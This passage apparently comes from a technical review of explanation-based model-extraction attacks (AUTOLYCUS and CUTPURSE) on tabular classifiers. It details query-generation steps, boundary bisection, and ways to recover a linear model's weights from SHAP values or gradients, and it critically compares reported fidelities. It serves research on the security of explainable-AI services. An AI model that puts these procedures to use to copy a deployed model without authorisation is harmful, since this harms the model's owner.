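4. For each of these features, they create new inputs that differ from the current one in that feature alone.
5. They drop any new input that they have already sent or queued, and add the rest to the back of the queue.
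6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out or every class has reached a cap on its number of examples.
7. They train many surrogates on the stored pairs and choose one by cross-validation.

Starting with seeds from every class guards against missed regions. If the hypothetical lender's form accepts incomes up to a million, a hundred uniform queries would produce only two or three refusals. An attacker who already holds one refused application can start from there. The cap in step 6 keeps a common class from taking up the whole training set.

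Step 4 depends on the explainer. LIME reports that feature $i$ lies in a bin from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and the attacker steps just outside the bin:

$$x_i' = l_i-\varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad x_i' = u_i+\varepsilon$$

SHAP gives no bin, so the attacker steps from the current value:

$$x_i' = x_i-\varepsilon_i \quad\text{or}\quad x_i' = x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

In the crop example of Oksuz and colleagues, the "orange" input has a humidity of 91.71, and the nearby bin edge is at about 88.5. The attacker keeps the other six measurements fixed and sends a new input with a humidity of 88.49. They do the same for potassium and phosphorus, the other two top-ranked features. If lowering the humidity changes the label, a boundary lies between 88.49 and 91.71 for these values of the other measurements. If it does not, the attacker has one more example of "orange". In both cases, the attacker adds the new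 input and its label to the training set.

With SHAP, the attacker would know that humidity matters but would have no reason to try 88.49. If the step were 1, the first new inputs would have humidities of 90.71 and 92.71, and getting below 88.5 would take four steps. AUTOLYCUS sets each feature's SHAP step according to the feature's scale in the auxiliary data, so a feature with a wider range gets a larger step.

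The size of the step past a LIME edge also matters. The crop example uses a step of about 0.01, but Magara and colleagues describe the published attack as using a step of 1, which would put the humidity at about 87.5. A step of 1 hardly changes an income, but it is larger than the entire range of a feature that runs from 0 to 0.5. Magara and colleagues scale the step to each feature in their own attack.

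### Choosing k

Each query adds up to $2k$ new inputs to the queue, one on either side of the queried input for each chosen feature. New inputs join the back of the queue, so the search is breadth-first. The attacker sends every input that is one change away from a seed before any that is two changes away. With a larger $k$, the attacker therefore tries more features but gets less far from the seeds.

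The crop data that Magara and colleagues use have 17 classes and seven features, and the budget is 1,000 queries. With one seed per class and $k=3$, the attacker sends 17 seeds, then up to 102 inputs with one change and up to 612 with two, which makes at most 731 queries. That leaves at least 269 for inputs with three changes, of which there could be up to 3,672. The input counts are upper limits because many steps lead back to inputs that the attacker has already sent.

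With $k=7$, the budget would run out before the search got past inputs with two changes, and the ranking would not matter because the attacker would change every feature. With $k=1$, the search could reach inputs five changes from a seed, but many of those changes would move the same feature back and forth. A feature that never tops a ranking would keep its seed value, so the surrogate could learn about it only from differences between seeds. For example, if age matters moderately for every loan applicant but is never the most important feature, the training data from one refused and one approved seed would contain only two ages, far too few to estimate its effect. Magara and colleagues use $k=3$ for both explainers, following the original attack.

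### Training and choosing the surrogate

Unlike in adaptive retraining, the attacker in AUTOLYCUS trains no model until all the queries have been made. The attacker chooses queries using the explanations instead of a provisional surrogate. This saves computation, but the attacker cannot tell which parts of the input space the final copy will get wrong.

Training many surrogates makes sense for trees because a tree-learning algorithm often breaks ties between equally good tests at random and can give a different tree each time. In their experiments, Magara and colleagues fit 20 surrogates for each decision tree, ten for each random forest and one for each of the other models.

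In cross-validation, the attacker repeatedly sets aside part of the collected pairs, trains on the rest and checks the surrogate on the part set aside. This needs no extra queries, but it measures agreement only on the kind of input the attack generated. Most of these inputs are a few changes away from a seed, so a surrogate that does well on them may do worse on ordinary applicants.

According to Magara and colleagues, the published experiments reported the surrogate that was most similar to the target on the evaluation set. A real attacker could make that choice only by sending the target a separate set of test inputs, which would use up part of the query budget. Choosing the surrogate this way also inflates the reported similarity, because the experiment uses the same score to select the surrogate and to report the result.

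### Bin edges and decision boundaries

With LIME's default settings, the bin edges in an explanation are only percentiles of the owner's background data. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that these data need not be the target's training data, and that an owner without any data can enter the edges by hand. The AUTOLYCUS abstract is therefore misleading about default LIME when it describes the attack as using LIME and SHAP "to infer decision boundaries", and so is the term "local boundaries", which Oksuz and colleagues still use in their review.

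The lender's tree tests income at 30,000 and debt at 10,000, while the nearest LIME edges are at 32,000 and 10,000. Suppose the attacker's seed is a refused applicant who earns 28,000 and owes 14,000, and the step is 1.

The attacker first raises the income to 32,001 and, separately, lowers the debt to 9,999. The lender approves both applicants. Each now lies in a neighbouring bin, so in the next round the attacker steps back across the same edges. An income of 31,999 still leads to approval, while a debt of 10,001 leads to refusal. The attacker has found the debt test to within two units, because the bin edge coincides with it. The income test could still be anywhere between 28,000 and 31,999, and more steps past bin edges will not narrow this range because there is no edge inside it.

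Tree-learning software usually puts a cut-off halfway between the closest training values with different labels. Here the cut-offs are 10,000 for debt and 29,999.5 for income. The income cut-off is almost right, but only because the seed happens to lie about as far below 30,000 as the edge lies above it. A refused seed with an income of 20,000 would have given a cut-off of 25,999.5. The surrogate would then approve heavily indebted applicants with incomes between 26,000 and 30,000, all of whom the lender refuses.

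Quartile edges can still be convenient places to query. They spread the inputs over the range of the real data, and a single step can cover a wide range of values that would take many queries with small SHAP steps.

LIME's documentation lists two alternatives to quartiles, deciles and entropy. Deciles are finer percentiles. The entropy option fits a small decision tree to each feature, using labels that the owner provides. The resulting bin edges mark values where those labels tend to change, so they may well fall close to the target's cut-offs. However, they are derived from the target only if the owner supplies its predictions as the labels.

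### What the attacker has to know already

AUTOLYCUS assumes that the attacker knows the feature ranges and the target's model family, and has some auxiliary data. The ranges let the attacker discard impossible inputs, such as a pH of 15, before sending them to the target.

The model family matters only in the last step, when the attacker trains the surrogate. An attacker who is unsure of the family can train a surrogate from each of several families on the same answers and keep the one that best matches answers held back for testing. Tramèr and colleagues call this "extract-and-test" and note that the attacker needs only one set of queries to the target for all the candidates.

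The need for auxiliary data is harder to avoid. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the success reported for extraction attacks is "mostly an artifact of underlying data access". If attackers already have plenty of data from the right domain, the target does little more than label it, and they might have trained a decent model without the target. The paper also points out that extraction papers report copying neural networks with one or two thousand queries, even though research on active learning, which faces much the same problem, reports less impressive results. It recommends testing attackers who have little or no data.

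This objection applies only partly to AUTOLYCUS, which generates most of its queries. Seventeen real labelled samples, one for each crop, would make a poor training set, but they give the attacker the rough location of every class. An attacker who starts from random inputs has to use queries to find those locations.

### CUTPURSE

Magara and colleagues identify two weaknesses in how AUTOLYCUS searches. The first is that it makes each new input by slightly changing an earlier one, so it may never query regions far from all the seeds. Oksuz and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they say that complex trees require larger and more diverse auxiliary data. The second weakness is that AUTOLYCUS crosses a boundary only by accident because, unlike line-search retraining, it never searches between two inputs with different labels.

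CUTPURSE addresses both weaknesses and makes no explanation calls. Before sending any queries, the attacker runs LIME's quartile procedure on their own auxiliary data. For the crop data, the attacker computes the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of seven measurements from 170 rows, which gives 21 numbers. The attacker keeps this grid fixed throughout the attack. Magara and colleagues found that recomputing it from the growing set of queries works less well, because those queries cluster near boundaries and no longer resemble ordinary data.

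The first phase generates diverse queries. The attacker makes candidate inputs by combining values from two existing inputs, such as one applicant's income and another's debt, or by changing some of the values in one. They discard candidates that are too far from every seed, where the limit is the 90th percentile of the distances between each seed and its nearest other seed. They then pick the remaining candidate that is farthest from everything already in the pool, and repeat. This makes the inputs differ from one another while keeping them fairly close to realistic data.

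The attacker queries the target with each of these inputs and keeps only those whose highest class probability exceeds 0.8. CUTPURSE needs confidence scores only for this filter, since its other steps use labels. The filter can discard useful examples. The lender's tree gives every refused applicant a refusal probability of exactly 0.80, so the filter would discard every refusal from this phase.

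The second phase searches for boundaries using pairs of seeds that the target labels differently. For each pair $(a,b)$, the attacker constructs a starting point from $a$. They choose five features at random and move each numeric one to the next grid edge toward $b$. The other numeric features get random values between those of $a$ and $b$, and each categorical feature takes its value from either $a$ or $b$. The attacker then bisects the line from this starting point to $b$ eight times, each time querying the midpoint and using its label to decide which half to keep.

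Suppose $a$ is an approved applicant who earns 60,000 and owes 4,000, and $b$ is the refused one who earns 28,000 and owes 14,000. If the next grid edges are 45,000 for income and 5,000 for debt, the search starts from those values. The lender approves the first midpoint, with an income of 36,500 and a debt of 9,500, and the next two, with incomes of 32,250 and 30,125. It refuses the fourth, with an income of 29,062.50 and a debt of 13,437.50. After eight midpoints, the attacker has located to within about 66 the income at which the decision changes. The bin edges alone had left a gap of almost 4,000.

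The direction of the search matters. Starting from the refused applicant, the next edges towards the approved one might be an income of 32,000 and a debt of 10,000, a combination the lender already approves. The rest of the line contains no boundary, so the lender would approve all eight midpoints. Unless the attacker checks the label of that combination first, the search adds eight ordinary examples but does not help locate the boundary.

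The number of available pairs also depends on the number of classes. With one seed per class, 17 crop classes give up to 136 pairs, while a two-class problem gives only one.

The third phase resembles AUTOLYCUS without the explanations. The attacker takes an input from the queue, queries it and chooses $k$ features at random rather than from a ranking. For each chosen numeric feature, they create one input just below the nearby grid edge and one just above it. They remove duplicates, replace values outside the known range with the nearest permitted value, and continue until they reach the budget or the class caps. Finally, they train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.

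Magara and colleagues limit the first phase to 15 queries and the second to ten pairs, or 80 queries, so together the two phases use at most 95 of a budget of 1,000. When the budget is 100, they limit the second phase to five pairs, but the two phases can still use 55 queries, leaving 45 for the seeds and the third phase.

CUTPURSE is meant for numeric features. In the experiments, each category has an integer code, and the grid treats these codes as measurements. If a mushroom's cap colours are numbered alphabetically, stepping past an edge might turn a grey cap green because the two words are next to each other in alphabetical order. LIME's bin edges have the same fault when the explainer treats coded categories as numbers, so AUTOLYCUS then gets no meaningful edges from the service either.

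## How closely the copies match the original

Oksuz and colleagues tested AUTOLYCUS on six public datasets. The smallest, Iris, describes 150 flowers by four measurements. The largest, Adult, holds 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other four cover crops, breast tumours, mushrooms and nursery school applications. They used the 75/15/10 split, one seed per class with LIME and five with SHAP, and k = 3. They repeated the attacks with ten sets of auxiliary data, trained 50 surrogates and reported averages.

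### The published results

On Iris, the copy of a decision tree agreed with its target on every test flower after ten queries. Iris is an easy case because two of the four measurements almost separate the three species. The test set also has only 22 or 23 flowers, so agreement on all of them is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a disagreement rate as high as about 12 per cent on such flowers.

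The larger datasets are more informative. A copy of a logistic regression on the Breast Cancer data had a fidelity of 99.2 per cent after 100 queries. After 1,000 queries on Adult, fidelity was 99.8 per cent for logistic regression and 93.7 per cent for a decision tree. Adult's test set has about 7,300 records, so the logistic regression and its copy disagreed on about 15 of them, and the decision tree and its copy disagreed on about 460.

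On Nursery, fidelity was about 91 per cent with LIME and 81 per cent with SHAP, although the SHAP attack started from five times as many seeds. Nursery's 12,960 records cover every possible combination of its eight categorical features, so a random test set estimates agreement over every input the target could receive. This is as close as these experiments come to measuring functional equivalence. A fidelity of 91 per cent would mean that the copy gives a different answer on about 1,170 of the 12,960 possible inputs.

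Oksuz and colleagues say in their abstract that they measured both accuracy and similarity, but they give accuracy figures only for the targets. The fidelities still limit the copies' accuracies, because a copy's accuracy cannot differ from its target's by more than the share of test inputs on which the two disagree. The Adult targets were right about 80 per cent of the time. The copy of the logistic regression disagreed with its target on 0.2 per cent of inputs, so its accuracy must also have been about 80 per cent. The copy of the tree disagreed on 6.3 per cent, so its accuracy was between about 74 and 86 per cent.

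### The comparison with exact attacks

According to the abstract, AUTOLYCUS needs far fewer queries than the best earlier attacks "while maintaining comparable accuracy and similarity". The difference is most striking for the Adult tree, where AUTOLYCUS used 1,000 queries, path finding needed 18,323 and IWAL (importance weighted active learning) needed 244,188. For the Iris tree, the figures were 10, 246 and 361.

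The path-finding and IWAL counts come from *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. Path finding aims for an exact copy, whereas AUTOLYCUS stopped at 1,000 queries with a copy that was wrong on about one in sixteen records. A fairer test would also stop path finding at 1,000 queries and measure how well its unfinished tree predicts.

The attacks also copied different trees. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* binned the numeric features, then turned both these and the categorical features into yes-or-no variables. The number of queries path finding needs depends heavily on how many leaves the tree has, so the count for one Adult tree is a poor guide to the count for another.

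The IWAL comparison has a different fault. IWAL keeps refining a provisional model using labels alone, and Oksuz and colleagues list its fidelity as 1. The original experiments measured accuracy, not fidelity, and their results rule out perfect agreement:

| Tree | Target's accuracy | IWAL copy's accuracy | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.2% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Iris | 86.8% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
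| Steak survey | 52.1% | 73.1% | 79.0% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a copy whose accuracy differs from the target's by 21 points must disagree with it on at least 21 per cent of the test data. The steak copy is much more accurate than its target, so it matches the target poorly.

For logistic regression, an exact attack can need fewer queries than AUTOLYCUS. The comparison figure for Adult, 1,485 queries, comes from Tramèr and colleagues' attack on Amazon's live service, where they also had to find the bin edges. When they attacked their own Adult model with known features, they needed 109 queries to make a copy that agreed with the target on every input tested. They needed 11 for their Breast Cancer model, which had ten features. AUTOLYCUS used 1,000 queries for Adult and 100 for Breast Cancer, and its copies still made a few errors.

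However, equation solving needs confidence scores, and AUTOLYCUS does not. AUTOLYCUS is closer to a label-only algorithm that *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* tested on linear classifiers. With 400 queries and no seeds, that algorithm recovered the Breast Cancer boundary almost perfectly. The distance between the original and copied weights was below 0.0001 after both sets were scaled to length one. By comparison, AUTOLYCUS's 100 queries do seem few, for an attacker who can accept one wrong label in 125.

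The query counts for AUTOLYCUS leave out the real examples of every class that its attacker holds and the explanation the attacker receives with each answer. LIME runs the target 5,000 times per explanation by default, so 1,000 AUTOLYCUS queries make the service run it five million times and are not the same amount of access as 1,000 ordinary label queries. Path finding requires the service to return leaf identifiers and, in its faster version, to accept incomplete inputs.

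### The re-measurement by Magara and colleagues

Magara and colleagues published new measurements for AUTOLYCUS alongside those for their own attack, CUTPURSE. They randomly split each dataset ten times and trained a new target for each split, so that no result depended on one unusually easy or difficult target. Within a split, both attacks had the same seeds and the same query limit. They reported the average fidelity of all the surrogates they trained, not just the best one.

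They also added random forests as a fifth kind of target and replaced Iris with Pendigits, a set of 10,992 handwritten digits, each described by 16 numbers. AUTOLYCUS received LIME explanations, including the bin edges. Each cell below gives the mean fidelity in per cent, first for AUTOLYCUS and then for CUTPURSE:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | k-nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Random forest |
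|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 80.4 / 91.6 | 80.9 / 75.4 | 66.6 / 63.1 | 77.6 / 89.9 | 82.2 / 91.3 |
| Pendigits | 67.5 / 86.1 | 73.1 / 84.1 | 62.8 / 68.9 | 42.7 / 49.6 | 51.2 / 73.4 |
| Breast Cancer | 62.6 / 78.0 | 86.8 / 88.9 | 71.4 / 73.8 | 68.8 / 73.4 | 76.6 / 82.5 |
| Adult | 79.5 / 86.4 | 87.7 / 89.9 | 83.8 / 86.7 | 71.0 / 71.2 | 79.8 / 87.5 |
| Nursery | 97.9 / 97.9 | 84.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 71.0 | 90.5 / 88.7 | 90.8 / 88.7 |
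| Mushroom | 83.6 / 80.8 | 65.6 / 79.7 | 77.6 / 70.4 | 83.7 / 77.3 | 80.7 / 75.7 |
| Average (computed) | 78.6 / 86.8 | 79.7 / 83.2 | 74.0 / 72.3 | 72.4 / 75.0 | 76.9 / 83.2 |

The paper gives overall means of 76.3 per cent for AUTOLYCUS and 80.1 per cent for CUTPURSE. The averages in the bottom row are computed from the cells above them.

These copies match their targets far less closely than the near-perfect copies in the earlier paper. A typical AUTOLYCUS copy gives a different label from its target on almost one test input in four. Only the Nursery logistic regression yielded copies that matched it on more than 95 per cent of inputs.

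The choice of dataset affects how closely the copies match more than the model family does. AUTOLYCUS's averages for each model family all lie between 72 and 80 per cent, but its average across the five families is 59.5 per cent on Pendigits and 89.0 per cent on Nursery. Decision trees are among the easier models to copy on Nursery but by far the hardest on Pendigits. A tree that sorts thousands of digits into ten classes by 16 measurements can easily have hundreds of leaves, and 1,000 queries that spread out from ten seeds will miss many of them.

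CUTPURSE's average advantage is 3.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.0 to 6.7. The interval reflects variation among the 30 combinations of dataset and family, so it can't be used to predict the advantage on a seventh dataset. After a correction for making 30 comparisons, CUTPURSE was reliably better in 12 of them.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from the four datasets with continuous features, where it averages 6.9 points. On Nursery and Mushroom, which are entirely categorical, CUTPURSE is 2.5 points worse on average. These two datasets also account for its poor results on k-nearest neighbours, where it is 10.5 points worse on Nursery and 7.2 points worse on Mushroom, but about two points better on average over the other four.

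Some of CUTPURSE's gain comes from how it sizes its steps, not from searching for boundaries or diverse inputs. It scales its steps to each feature, whereas the AUTOLYCUS runs in the table used a step of 1 for everything. When Magara and colleagues gave both attacks the same step rule on the continuous-feature datasets, CUTPURSE led by 5.5 points with scaled steps and 4.0 with steps of 1. Its lead was 3.3 points over AUTOLYCUS with whichever rule suited AUTOLYCUS better on each target.

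Of the two phases that CUTPURSE adds to AUTOLYCUS, boundary search contributed 1.6 points on average and diverse queries 1.8. Naive Bayes gained mostly from diverse queries (6.4 points), as one might expect, since it has to estimate how each feature is distributed within each class. Random forests and logistic regression gained mostly from boundary search (4.7 and 2.5 points).

That experiment used the older protocol, with a single target for each dataset and family, and one of its results shows why retraining the target is worthwhile. Diverse queries appeared to add 34 points to the fidelity of the naive Bayes copy on Adult, but over ten retrained targets the full CUTPURSE method beats AUTOLYCUS there by only 2.2 points. The two experiments differ in other ways too, as the first gave CUTPURSE the service's explanations, but a 34-point gain on one target is still a poor guide to the gain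 on another.

CUTPURSE's additional phases can also do more harm than good when queries are scarce. They can use more than half of a 100-query budget, and in some cases CUTPURSE's copy then matches the original less closely than AUTOLYCUS's. In the examples that Magara and colleagues report, CUTPURSE has overtaken AUTOLYCUS by the 250-query mark.

### Why the two papers disagree

For the Adult tree, one paper reports a fidelity of 93.7 per cent and the other 71.0 per cent for what is nominally the same attack with the same budget. The experiments had little else in common:

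| | Oksuz and colleagues | Magara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| Records | 48,842 | 32,561 |
| Features | 14 | 11 |
| Explainer | SHAP | LIME |
| Seeds per class | 5 | 1 |
| Step size | optimised | 1 |
| Targets | one | ten, retrained on new splits |

The explainer may be the most important difference. Oksuz and colleagues acknowledge that LIME did poorly on the Adult tree, so a low figure with LIME partly confirms their finding. Nursery with LIME is the closest thing to a repeated measurement, and the papers agree fairly well on it. The earlier paper reports about 91 per cent, and the five AUTOLYCUS results in the later paper average 89.0 per cent.

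The papers also differ in which surrogate results they report. According to Magara and colleagues, the original experiments reported only the best surrogate, whereas Oksuz and colleagues say their own results are averages.

Both descriptions could be true. The Breast Cancer data has 85 test inputs, so a single copy can score 100 per cent or 98.8 per cent but nothing in between. The published 99.2 per cent must therefore be an average over several copies. A total of seven disagreements across ten runs would produce that figure, and the copy from each run could have been the best of a batch of 50.

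Choosing the best of 50 copies raises the reported fidelity, but probably not enough to explain the gap on Adult. If the copies' fidelities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best will be about 4.5 points above the mean. A gap between 71.0 and 93.7 per cent would require a standard deviation of about ten points, which is a lot for trees that learned from the same queries and differ only in how the software broke ties.

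This explanation does not work at all for logistic regression. Fitting a logistic regression twice to the same data gives practically the same model, and Magara and colleagues fit only one for each attack. Yet the gap on Adult (99.8 against 79.5 per cent) is nearly as large as the decision tree's, and the gap on Breast Cancer (99.2 against 62.6 per cent) is much larger.

The step size may explain part of the poor match on Breast Cancer. About half of the 30 features in the version that Magara and colleagues use have a range of less than 1, so for those features a step of 1 past a bin edge gives a value that no real tumour would have. CUTPURSE, with scaled steps, reached 78.0 per cent, which is still 21 points below the earlier result. The published settings do not explain the remaining gap.

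There is no sign that the original numbers were a mistake. The journal that published Oksuz and colleagues gave their code its "Reproduced" badge, which means that reviewers could regenerate the main results by running it under the published settings. On the code's page, Oksuz and colleagues mention "many bugs, runtime issues" that they found while tidying it up. In the later experiments, other reasonable settings gave much lower numbers, and a real attacker would not know in advance which settings suit the target.

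### Adult against a constant guess

About 76 per cent of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less. If a target puts the same share of people in that class, a "copy" that always answers "$50,000 or less" has a fidelity of 76 per cent without making any queries.

By this standard, neither attack copied the Adult tree in the later experiments. AUTOLYCUS reached 71.0 per cent agreement and CUTPURSE 71.2, both about five points below the constant guess. The copies may still have learned something about the tree. Both attacks start with equal numbers of seeds from the two classes and cap how many examples of each they collect, so the surrogate trains on a more balanced mix than the real population. It therefore tends to predict high incomes too often, which lowers its agreement on the majority class even if it matches many of the target's high-income predictions. Agreement within each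 class would show whether the copies learned anything, but the published figures do not separate the classes.

The other Adult copies do better. AUTOLYCUS scores 79.5 per cent for logistic regression, 79.8 for random forests, 83.8 for nearest neighbours and 87.7 for naive Bayes. The margin over a constant guess is uncertain, however, because classifiers trained on unbalanced data often predict the common class even more often than it occurs. If the targets answered "$50,000 or less" for 85 per cent of people, the first three copies would also score below the constant guess, and CUTPURSE's copies of the same targets, at 86.4 to 87.5 per cent, would score barely above it. The earlier paper's results are less doubtful. Against a baseline of 76 per cent, a fidelity of 93.7 per cent removes about three quarters of the disagreement that a constant guess would leave, and 99.8 removes nearly all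 of it.

The constant-guess baseline helps interpret several other cells. In the 569-record Breast Cancer data, 63 per cent of the tumours are benign, so AUTOLYCUS's 62.6 per cent fidelity for logistic regression is about what an attacker would get by calling every tumour benign. The tree copies on Pendigits have the lowest fidelities of all, at 42.7 and 49.6 per cent, but these are still far above the roughly 10 per cent that a constant guess would score.

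Pendigits also allows a more demanding baseline. The attacker holds about 1,100 real digits from that dataset. CUTPURSE uses them to calculate percentiles but sends only ten to the target as seeds. The attacker could instead use all 1,000 queries on real digits and train on the answers. None of the attacks that Magara and colleagues compare does this, and for the decision tree it would very probably beat 49.6 per cent.

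## What the explanations add to the attack

AUTOLYCUS combines a search, a few real seeds and an explanation for every query, so its fidelity figures do not show how much the explanations contribute. In *SoK*, their 2026 review of 25 attack studies, Oksuz and colleagues define the comparison that would show it. For an attack $A$ and a measure of success $M$, such as fidelity, the explanation adds

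$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}}=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q)$$

Here $o$ is the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's prior knowledge and $Q$ the query budget. Only $e$ must change, but the review notes that many studies also change something else, such as the query strategy. The AUTOLYCUS experiments have the same problem because their baseline is a surrogate trained on the seeds without any queries. The improvement over it therefore combines the effect of the explanations with that of up to a thousand labelled examples.

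Explanations also differ in what they disclose. LIME and SHAP show which features mattered for a prediction. An attacker can also use LIME's bin edges to choose values for the next query. Gradients can reveal the slope of the target's own boundary, and counterfactual explanations can reveal a point right beside it.

### The argument for guided queries

Oksuz and colleagues argue that an attacker without explanations has to send "blind" queries, many of which don't improve the surrogate. An attacker with explanations can change the features the target relied on. They call the SHAP version "semi-blind" because a SHAP value doesn't give a direction or distance for the next step. In their experiments, SHAP did worse than LIME when both started from the same number of seeds.

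Other results suggest that the ranking matters less than this. On Nursery, the SHAP attack caught up with LIME once the attacker changed nearly all the features instead of the top three. On Breast Cancer, a higher $k$ (the number of top-ranked features the attacker changes) produced perfect copies. For logistic regression on Adult, the best fidelity was 77 per cent with $k=1$, about what a constant guess would score, and 95 per cent with $k=5$. Leaving features out clearly lowered fidelity, but an attacker who changes every feature does not need a ranking, and none of these experiments compared the five top-ranked features with five random ones.

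### Rankings against random choice

Magara and colleagues made that comparison for 30 combinations of dataset and model family. They ran AUTOLYCUS with the three top-ranked features and with three random ones, using the same seeds, targets and budget. With SHAP, using the top-ranked features instead of random ones changed fidelity by −0.16 points on average (95 per cent interval −1.77 to +1.35). With LIME, where both versions used the bin edges, the average change was −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18).

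These averages combine gains and losses. The table gives the mean effect of using the ranking for each model family, in percentage points, computed from the published results:

| Target | SHAP ranking | LIME ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Naive Bayes | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| k-nearest neighbours | +0.3 | +3.2 |
| Decision tree | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| Random forest | +1.3 | −1.8 |

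The clearest gains were on Mushroom, where the SHAP ranking added 9.8 points for the decision tree and 6.9 for the random forest. The LIME ranking added 5.3 and 7.7 points, so the gains are probably not specific to one explainer. Mushroom has 21 features, and a random choice of three includes any given feature only a seventh of the time. If the tree tests only a few features, most random changes are wasted. By the same reasoning, the Breast Cancer tree, with 30 features, should also gain a lot, but the SHAP ranking added 2.3 points and the LIME ranking subtracted 2.7. Magara and colleagues found no rule for predicting which targets would benefit.

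The largest losses with SHAP were for logistic regression, at 11.2 points on Mushroom and 10.2 on Nursery. This is probably because logistic regression has a weight for every feature, so the surrogate needs examples in which every feature varies. An attacker who follows a ranking keeps returning to the same few features, while one who chooses at random eventually covers them all.

### What bin edges contribute

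To measure the effect of using the bin edges, Magara and colleagues compared two versions of the attack that changed the same three LIME-ranked features. One version moved each feature 1 past the edges of its current bin, and the other moved it 1 from its current value. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. The effect was reliably positive in 12 of the 30 combinations. It was largest for logistic regression on the crop data, where fidelity rose from 39.5 to 80.4 per cent.

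Most of the average gain comes from the crop data, where the mean gain is 28.3 points, compared with 7.5 on Pendigits and between 0.3 and 1.3 on each of the other four datasets. Without the crop data, the overall average would be about 2.3 points. In two cases, the edges made the results considerably worse, by 10.2 points for logistic regression on Breast Cancer and 8.7 on Mushroom.

The bin edges probably help on the crop data because they let the attacker take bigger steps. One step past an edge can cross a quarter of the real data, while a query moved by several steps of 1 still describes much the same field. For the crop tree, the advantage of using edges grew from 19.9 to 38.0 points as the budget increased, as one would expect if the queries made without edges stayed near their seeds.

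Any larger step may therefore have produced some of the 6.66 points. Oksuz and colleagues scaled their SHAP steps to each feature's spread, which also moves the attacker away from the seed without using a bin edge. Magara and colleagues did not test such steps, so their result may overstate how much the edges themselves contribute.

### Grids from the attacker's own data

LIME's default edges are percentiles of the owner's background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate their own. Magara and colleagues tested whether the attacker's edges work as well as the service's, using the 12 combinations in which the service's edges had reliably helped. They ran the same search with no edges, with edges from the target's training data, and with edges from the attacker's tenth of the dataset.

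The attacker's grid did as well as the service's. The service's grid was 0.71 points worse on average (interval −1.51 to +0.01), and its advantage in single cases ranged from −3.4 to +1.1 points. If anything, the choice of cases favoured the service, because Magara and colleagues selected them for the high scores of the service's edges. Some of those scores were probably raised by chance, which would not have helped the attacker's grid.

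On the crop data, the attacker needed only one input per class, or 17 rows, to calculate a grid that worked about as well as the service's. It added 40.7 points for logistic regression and 38.2 for the decision tree, compared with 40.9 and 38.0 for the service's grid. A quartile estimated from 17 random rows is typically off by about ten percentile points, so the exact position of the edges can hardly matter. On Pendigits, the attacker needed more data. For logistic regression, a grid calculated from one input per class added 12.9 points and one from five per class added 16.6, compared with 18.6 for the service's grid.

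LIME's entropy edges may fall closer to the target's cut-offs than quartiles do, and Magara and colleagues report seven combinations in which they helped. In all seven, the service's entropy edges added less than its quartiles. For logistic regression on the crop data, they added 20.3 points, compared with 40.9 for the quartiles. An attacker could also imitate the entropy edges, using the target's answers to two inputs per class as labels. Results with the attacker's edges ranged from 2.7 points better to 3.7 points worse than with the service's.

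Average fidelity over all 30 combinations gives a similar picture:

| Features to change | No bin edges | With bin edges |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.8% | 76.8% (attacker's own grid) |
| LIME-ranked | 69.6% | 76.3% (service's grid) |

The attacker in the top right cell receives no explanations, yet does about as well as the full AUTOLYCUS attack in the bottom right. The difference of about half a point is well within the uncertainty.

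The service's grid helps more when the attacker's data is unrepresentative. Magara and colleagues gave the attacker data from only some of the classes, while the target and the test data covered all of them. With 11 of the 17 crops or 7 of the 10 digits, the service's grid was 1.2 points better on average. With 6 crops or 4 digits, it was 5.4 points better on average. It was better in all eight cases tested with these fewer classes, by as much as 10.5 points for the Pendigits tree.

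For instance, an attacker who holds only dry-climate crops would calculate rainfall edges that are all too low. The service's edges would show that other crops grow in much wetter places, which discloses something about the owner's data but not about the model. The inaccurate edges are also a small part of the attacker's problem. In the severe case, the attacker lost 20.2 points from having no seeds from the missing classes, 1.3 points from calculating the grid from the restricted data, and 26.7 points from both together. Even with both restrictions, the attacker's own grid was 20.4 points better than no grid.

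### When attribution values reveal the model

AUTOLYCUS uses SHAP values only to rank features, and the tests by Magara and colleagues do not cover other uses. For some targets, the values themselves are enough to work out the model. If the owner applies SHAP to the log-odds of a logistic regression and treats the features as independent, each contribution is $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-E(x_i))$. The averages $E(x_i)$ are unknown, but they cancel when the attacker subtracts the contributions for two inputs:

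$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')=w_i(x_i-x_i')$$

For the earlier target, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, the SHAP values change by exactly 2 and −1 between the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). If the service also returns the average log-odds, adding it to the SHAP values for (0,0) gives the constant. Two queries are therefore enough for any number of features, whereas an attacker with only scores needs $d+1$.

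Naive Bayes is vulnerable too, because its log-odds are also a sum with one term per feature. Recovering a model with ten features of four values each took 31 scores. With SHAP values, four inputs are enough if together they include every value of every feature. If the owner explains probabilities instead of log-odds, the S-shaped curve mixes the features together and the subtraction no longer works.

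Attackers can also train the surrogate to reproduce the explanations along with the labels. The review by Oksuz and colleagues singles out one attack on image classifiers, DTMEA, for fairly comparing this method with training on predictions alone. Using the explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points on two easy datasets and up to 9.3 on two harder ones. The targets were neural networks, so these figures are weak evidence of how much explanations would help in copying small tabular models.

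The review concludes that no type of explanation is always the most dangerous. The danger depends on whether the explanation contains the quantity an attack needs. A SHAP value for a linear model's log-odds contains that quantity, but a default bin edge contains no information about the target.

### Gradients

A gradient lists how fast the target's output changes with each feature. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) show in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model, because the gradient of $f(x)=w\cdot x$ is $w$ at every input.

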